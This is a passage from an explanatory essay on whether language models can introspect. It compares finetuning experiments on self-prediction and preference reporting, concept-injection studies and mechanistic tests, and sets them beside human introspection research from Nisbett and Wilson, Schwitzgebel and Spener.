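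Blandfort and Pawar then trained models on single responses, as Binder and colleagues had. Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of its next response rose from 46% to 74%, which supports the earlier finding that models can learn to do this. But the correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour across situations rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. At least in these models, predicting a response to one prompt seems to be a separate ability from knowing how one tends to behave.

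Their proposed explanation is that a model's response to a prompt already exists in the calculations that produce it, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A rate across hundreds of situations doesn't exist in any one calculation, so the model would have to memorise it. Their experiments couldn't look inside the models to test this.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

Plunkett and colleagues gave models arbitrary preferences that could not be inferred from general knowledge. They invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth choosing a condo, and assigned each one five random weights between −100 and +100 for features such as ceiling height. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the weights.

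To check that the models had learned the preferences, the researchers gave them new choices and calculated the weights that best explained their decisions. For GPT-4o, these weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each feature. GPT-4o's reports correlated with the weights calculated from its choices at 0.54, and GPT-4o mini's at 0.50. Without the finetuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at 0.10 and −0.01.

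Nobody could guess from general knowledge that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, so this is good evidence that the reports were specific to the finetuned models. It is weaker evidence of privileged access. A statistician with Macbeth's 50 choices could also estimate his weights, and the researchers didn't compare the models with an outsider who had seen the same examples. They also grant that the models may not have introspected at all. Training on the choices might have taught the models both to choose small condos for Macbeth and to describe him as liking them, without either behavior depending on the other.

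Further training on examples of correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75, even for characters whose reports weren't among the examples. For new characters whose preferences the researchers had not assigned, it raised GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71. This last result is the most useful in practice and the hardest to interpret, because without assigned weights a model chooses according to its ordinary ideas of what such a person would want, and other models probably have similar ideas. Another model with the same training might have predicted GPT-4o's weights just as well.

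### What each design could detect

These experiments disagree less than their titles suggest, because a positive result in each would establish a different kind of self-knowledge:

| Experiment | What success would show |
|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues: predict single responses better than another model with the same training | The model can anticipate a short response in a way that a dissimilar model can't learn from examples |
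| Song and colleagues: match one's own sentence probabilities better than a similar model's | The model's answers draw on its own probabilities, beyond what it shares with its relatives |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues: judge one's own temperature better than another reader | The model detects a setting by some means other than the text |
| Blandfort and Pawar: predict rates better than generic questions and other models do | The model knows where its own conduct departs from that of AI agents in general |
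| Plunkett and colleagues: report randomly assigned weights | The model can put into words a preference that it learned only from examples |

None of these experiments planted a state inside a model and tested whether the model could detect it, as researchers do in concept injection. Nor did any of them show that a model can, without special training, correctly describe how its everyday behavior differs from other models'. An engineer who wants to know how a model differs should measure its behavior, or that of a closely related model if that isn't possible.

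However, an agent can have a good self-model without privileged access. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a system able to look up records of its own behaviour could describe itself accurately in the first person without introspection. In the same way, the programmer learns from her log that she is slow with databases.

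## Whether tested predictions can support reports of inner states

The programmer's log won't show whether she finds databases tedious or why she chose one over another. Most reports of feelings and reasons are like this, because no later event settles whether they were true. If she is usually right about things that other people can check, that is a good reason to trust her about the rest only if the same ability produces both kinds of report and works about as well for both.

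### Stockings and dreams

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

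Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices using general ideas about why anyone would choose something. In related experiments, people who had only heard about the situation gave much the same explanations as the participants. A baseline drawn from these outsiders' explanations would therefore have matched the participants' own reports.

The shoppers were wrong about what caused their choice, though, and they may have been right that the last pair felt smoothest. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people often know what they are feeling or attending to, and doubted mainly that they can observe the processes behind their judgements. Also, no shopper could have discovered the effect of position from a single choice. The experiment is good evidence that people sincerely give reasons they haven't observed, but it doesn't show that a shopper is wrong when she says she bought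 the cheapest pair because she had only five dollars.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel extends the doubt to experiences themselves. According to a PhilArchive summary of his book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, most people in the 1950s told researchers that they dreamed in black and white. In the 1960s, when most films were in colour, most reported dreams had colour in them. Dreams may have changed along with films, but people may instead have described their dreams in terms of the films they knew. People describe dreams from memory, so the example casts less doubt on reports of current experiences, such as "I have a headache".

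Schwitzgebel calls himself "a despairing and conflicted friend" of introspection in *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (Schwitzgebel, 2013), and he grants that some facts about our visual experience are too obvious to get wrong. Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, argues that Schwitzgebel's case for pessimism doesn't achieve its aims, but also speculates about why some experiences seem harder to introspect than others. They disagree about where introspection can be trusted, and finding that out requires some way of testing it.

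### Thermometers before there was a standard

Alvin Goldman (2004, quoted in Spener 2015, *Calibrating Introspection*) writes that introspection, like any scientific instrument, raises the problem of calibration. Researchers have to find the conditions under which it works and the kinds of statement for which it is accurate.

Reports of inner states are hard to check from outside. In the abstract of *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, Goldman describes a traditional rule that scientific evidence must come from methods that different investigators can use and that lead them to agree. Different investigators can't introspect the same mind, yet scientists who study consciousness regularly rely on what their subjects tell them.

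McKilliam discusses an objection, which he associates with Goldman among others, to using behavioural tests to check introspective reports. Someone who can describe a light and point to it has presumably seen it. But we believe that pointing goes with seeing because we noticed the connection in our own case, by introspection. If introspection is our only reason to trust the test, it is hard to see how the test could overrule an introspective report.

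Early thermometers were in a similar position. People first trusted them because their readings rose and fell with sensations of hot and cold, and there was no better standard to compare them with. Today we correct our sensations by the thermometer. McKilliam, who takes the example from Hasok Chang and Matthias Michel, reconstructs the reasoning in two steps:

1. Sensations of heat and the expansion of fluids agree so closely that they probably have a common cause, which we call temperature.
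2. When they disagree, we should accept whichever explanation accounts best for everything we know. If two buckets of water feel different, the thermometer gives the same reading for both, and nobody can find a fault in the thermometer, the hand is probably wrong.

People can therefore trust a thermometer over the kind of sensation that first gave them a reason to trust it. This answers the objection logically, but it helps with introspection only if we can find physical effects that agree with people's reports as closely as thermometer readings agree with what the hand feels.

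McKilliam thinks researchers have begun to find such effects for visual imagery. If you look at a green grid with one eye and a red grid with the other, you see them alternately, and imagining the green one beforehand makes you more likely to see it first. A 2018 experiment found almost no such effect in people who say they have no visual imagery. In later experiments, scary stories raised these people's skin conductance less than other people's, but there was no such difference for scary pictures. Their pupils also didn't respond when they tried to imagine bright objects. Some findings fit less well. For example, people who reported weak imagery showed the usual pattern when they had to rotate shapes in their minds.

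McKilliam argues that someone who reports vivid imagery but shows none of these effects is probably mistaken about her own experience, provided researchers have ruled out a fault in the experiments. It is harder to interpret the case of someone who denies having imagery but shows all the effects, because she could be wrong, or her imagery could be unconscious. McKilliam suggests looking for other signs of a third group of people, who have imagery without experiencing it.

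This method works only if most reports are already roughly right, and it detects an unusual report better than an error everyone makes. If everybody overstated the vividness of their imagery by one point on a questionnaire, their scores would correlate with the physical effects exactly as well as before.

### What a pizza order can show

Spener looks for the missing outcomes in everyday life. When you choose between a large pizza and a small one, you judge how hungry you feel, order accordingly and usually end up satisfied. A birdwatcher judges whether things look blurred to her and turns the focusing wheel until they look sharp. Nobody else can observe the hunger or the blur, but anyone can see whether you finish the pizza and whether she identifies the bird.

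Spener calls these "introspection-reliant abilities" because people can exercise them by using introspective knowledge. She proposes that we can reasonably accept an introspective judgement when doing so helps explain why someone has such an ability, even if they aren't using it at the time. For example, you can know that you are hungry without ordering food, and that knowledge is part of why you can order well.

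This also gives Spener a reply to Schwitzgebel, who compares our confidence in introspection to that of a boastful person whom nobody corrects. She thinks we do get plenty of correction. For example, someone who misjudges her hunger leaves food on the plate or is still hungry after the meal.

One difficulty is that people can succeed without introspecting. For example, you may order a medium pizza because that size has worked before. Spener accepts this and claims only that introspection is sometimes the best explanation of success. We can separate habit from introspection by looking at unusual days. If you skipped lunch and correctly ordered more than usual, habit alone can't explain your success.

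Spener's proposal also limits how much each success supports. Ordering food well requires knowing whether you are very hungry, moderately hungry or hardly hungry at all, so it supports reports at about that level of detail, but not claims about the exact degree of hunger. Focusing binoculars on a sandpiper requires more detailed judgements about blur, but it doesn't require knowing whether blur is part of what an experience represents, so success doesn't support claims about that.

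The same limit applies to the programmer. If her error rate confirms that she is good at noticing when she is too tired to work safely, her colleagues have reason to believe her when she says she is tired. They have no similar reason to believe her account of why she became a programmer.

### Training a model on questions with known answers

Language models have learned from human writing about feelings, so a model can convincingly describe an inner life whether or not it has one. In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long proposed a way to make such reports more informative. Developers would train a model to answer many questions about itself with answers they could check, and try not to reward any particular answer to questions about consciousness or feelings. Perez and Long hoped that the model would develop something like introspection and also use it to answer the questions about consciousness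 and feelings. They suggested checking whether those answers stayed consistent across contexts and whether evidence from inside the model supported them.

The proposal assumes that the model will apply the ability it learns from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. Testing the model on new kinds of checkable question can support part of this assumption. Suppose there is a 30% chance that training has produced a general ability and a 70% chance that it has produced only narrow skills. A model with the general ability would pass such a test 90% of the time, and a model with only narrow skills would pass 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, three passes raise the probability of a general ability to about 97%.

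But all those tests used questions with checkable answers. A model that could report all its checkable states but only imitated human writing about feelings would have passed just as often. More tests of this kind cannot distinguish that model from the one Perez and Long hoped for. To rule it out, researchers need an independent reason to think that reports of checkable states and reports of feelings come from the same process.

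The existing evidence for wide transfer isn't encouraging. Blandfort and Pawar's training helped Llama predict its next response but hardly helped it describe how it tends to behave. If an ability doesn't extend from one kind of behaviour to another, we shouldn't assume that it extends to feelings.

Geiping (2026) argues in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* that Perez and Long's proposal combines two abilities, proprioception and introspection. Proprioception is people's sense of where their limbs are, and anyone who looks can check whether they are right. Geiping thinks most of the training questions Perez and Long suggested are of this kind, while the questions they ultimately wanted to answer require introspection.

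Geiping trained models to report facts about their own processing. Some language models contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. A model might be asked which expert in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one of the models, each layer has 256 experts, so a random guess would be right about once in 256 tries. The software records the true answer, but it never appears in the text. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer several kinds of question like this without losing other abilities.

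The answers have to describe the model as it is when it gives them, and training can change the model, as it did in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments. Geiping therefore argues for taking each answer from the current version of the model.

These experiments make it look feasible for an agent to validate its model of itself by testing its past predictions. They don't make it more plausible that such tests can support reports of inner states, because a person can know exactly where her arm is and still be wrong about why she raised it.

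### Putting the thought in first

Researchers can also create an inner state in a model and ask it to report the state. Lindsey did this with Claude models at Anthropic, using a method called concept injection (*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026).

To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about dust and recorded its activations, the numbers that a network calculates as it processes text. Subtracting the average activations for other words left a pattern specific to dust. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. On control trials, Lindsey asked the same question without injecting a pattern.

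A trial counted as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought, did so before mentioning the word, identified the concept correctly and remained coherent. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. The standard models made no false claims in 100 control trials.

To check whether injections simply make a model say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. It didn't say yes more often. However, the wording of the main question mattered a good deal. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but just two of the 50 injection trials suggested that it had noticed the injected concept.

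A yes from such a model is much stronger evidence than a no. Zero false alarms in 100 trials are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If a model detects 20% of injections and raises false alarms 3% of the time, a yes multiplies the odds of an injection by nearly seven, while a no lowers a 50% probability only to about 45%. In one trial, after Lindsey had injected "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean was calm.

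Lindsey could check only part of even a successful report. After an injection of the concept "constellations", the model named the concept correctly and said that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared vividly in its processing. Lindsey could confirm the injection and its concept, but not the vividness, and warns that such details may be invented. So a correct answer about one part of an inner state didn't confirm the rest of the report, let alone reports of other states.

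Lindsey sets four conditions for an introspective report. It must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from reading its own earlier output. The model must also have represented that it was in that state before reporting it. Lindsey's experiments test the first three conditions directly but offer only indirect evidence for the fourth.

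### When the prompt looks like an injection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argued in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026) that evidence of this kind does not meet two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning here that the model can't get the answer from its input alone. The second is "second-order computation", meaning that the report comes from a representation about another of the model's representations, not just from ordinary processing.

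#### Answers that were already in the text

Singh and colleagues first re-examined experiments in which Li Ji-An and colleagues had shown a model a set of sentences about everyday actions, some of them unethical. Li Ji-An's team sorted the sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, gave the model some labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. The model did well, which looked like introspection because the labels came from its own activations.

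But the groups largely matched the split between ethical and unethical actions, so the model could have learned the labels by reading the sentences. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with labels based on an arbitrary pattern in the activations. The model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would have reached by always giving the more common label. This is good evidence that the model can't easily access its activations, although an arbitrary pattern might be hard to learn from a few examples even with such access.

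Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which prompts contradicted what a model had learned, for example by claiming that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to report how strongly it held each belief, as measured from its activations, by choosing one of three levels. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that received only the input codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no information about the conflict. Across two models and two beliefs, the models had been right 42% to 54% of the time, and the classifiers were right 50% to 57% of the time.

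The classifiers may have had more examples to learn from than the models had in their prompts, so this wasn't a fair comparison of learning ability. But it still shows that the names contain enough information to explain the models' success, perhaps because models know more about famous places. The models may still have used their activations, but their scores are no evidence that they did.

#### Three kinds of trial

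Concept injection avoids this problem because the injected word never appears in the prompt. Singh and colleagues object that "somebody altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" were true on exactly the same trials. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would have done just as well at noticing injections.

They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up constantly, but nothing altered its activations directly. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had both reproduced Lindsey's basic result, with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but both often misclassified the new trials as injections.

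That could have happened because the question offered no better answer. Singh and colleagues therefore let the models choose between an injected thought, a manipulated prompt and no manipulation. Llama performed near chance and favoured "injected thought", while Qwen favoured "no manipulation". Gemma-3-27B, which had also largely reproduced Lindsey's result, failed with three options too.

The models failed even though the manipulated prompts were in plain view, and a careful reader could have identified them without any introspection. This suggests the models' answers were only loosely connected to what had happened, and makes their apparent success on the simpler test less impressive.

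The result may not apply to Claude, because Singh and colleagues couldn't inject concepts into Anthropic's models. Lindsey had also found that Claude models could name a concept injected while they read a sentence and still copy out the sentence correctly. This shows some ability to keep an injected thought apart from the text, but nobody had tested those models on the separate ability to recognise whether an unusual state came from the prompt or from an injection.

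### Whether the mechanism matters

A model could pass the test with three options without meeting the second condition. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate even if the model represented nothing about its own states. They compare the rule to a bimetallic strip, which bends as the temperature changes but doesn't thereby represent temperature.

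A bimetallic strip is still a good thermometer, however. Similarly, an engineer who wants to detect tampering with a model needs a detector that works, and she can measure how well it works by tampering with the model herself. The second condition seems unnecessary for reports she can check this way. Singh and colleagues could accept this, since they set out the condition for introspection in the strong sense, not for every useful report.

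The mechanism matters when she wants to rely on reports she can't check. If the model responds only to the size of its activations, its reports will fail when activations are large without tampering, or when tampering leaves their size unchanged. Singh and colleagues suggest testing both cases. They would also look for signs that the model uses the information elsewhere, for example by becoming more cautious. They admit they have no test that would settle the matter, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

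### Looking for shared computation

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (October 2026) proposed a more limited test of the mechanism, which checks whether the parts of a model that produce a decision also produce its report about that decision. If the same parts produce both, that is some evidence that the report is true because of how the model decides, and not by coincidence.

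They used Plunkett and colleagues' method of giving models random preferences on behalf of invented characters. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to make the choices but not to describe them. The model learned to choose well long before it could report how it was choosing. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated with the assigned preferences at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the preferences behind its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83.

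This gave Atkinson and colleagues two versions of a model that both chose well but differed greatly in how accurately they described themselves. They taught each version the preferences of new characters by training small sets of extra weights, and kept 32 matched pairs in which one model reported accurately and the other didn't. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the new weights contributed to its choices and, separately, to its reports. They then compared the two patterns with a measure that gives 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

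The average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched off all the new weights except those that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the new weights' effect on the other task remained. To preserve the same share of the effect, they had to keep 8 to 12 times as many parts in the inaccurate reporters as in the accurate ones.

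One possible explanation is where the model stores its preferences. In the version that reported accurately, information about preferences lay five or six layers earlier, where the parts that turn knowledge into words may be able to use it. Training only the early layers of a smaller model made its reports more accurate, which supports this idea.

The test works better for groups than for single models, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues also note that a low score is weak evidence against a report. In the main comparison, every accurate reporter came from the later version of the model and every inaccurate one from the earlier version, so some of the difference in scores could reflect other changes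 during training.

The test also had to be calibrated. Atkinson and colleagues knew which models were accurate because they could calculate the preferences from the models' choices. Once they had reason to trust the test, they could compare models without reading the reports. Extending the test to feelings would be harder, since researchers would first have to identify the process that a report of boredom is supposed to share.

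### What a checker and a reporter each need

Shared parts are a weakness in a checker, but the purpose of a report about a decision is to describe how the agent actually decided, including any mistakes.

Suppose the researchers wanted a model to give ceiling height a weight of −60 when it chooses a condo for Macbeth, but the model learned −40. If someone asks how heavily it weighs ceiling height, the accurate answer is −40. A report that draws on the same stored value as the model's choices will match that answer and will change if further training changes the value. But the model did not learn the intended preference, and a checker that used the model's own value as its standard would miss that error.

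Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers seem to have had the opposite problem, because their ideas about what makes good stockings were largely independent of whatever had drawn them to the pair on the right. That independence could help someone judge whether they had chosen sensibly, since a person who cares about the knit can see that the four pairs are the same. But it also made the shoppers' ideas a poor guide to why they chose as they did.

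A model's report about its choice can be incomplete even if some of the same internal parts produce both. For example, a model might use a stored preference about ceiling height for both its choice and its report, while a bias towards the first option affects only the choice. The report would then be right about ceiling height but omit the bias.

An agent that wants to understand and correct its decisions therefore needs an account that draws on the thinking behind them and a check that doesn't depend on that thinking, and one process can't easily provide both. The programmer needs the account to learn why she keeps underestimating database jobs, and the check to find out whether the thinking behind her estimates is any good.
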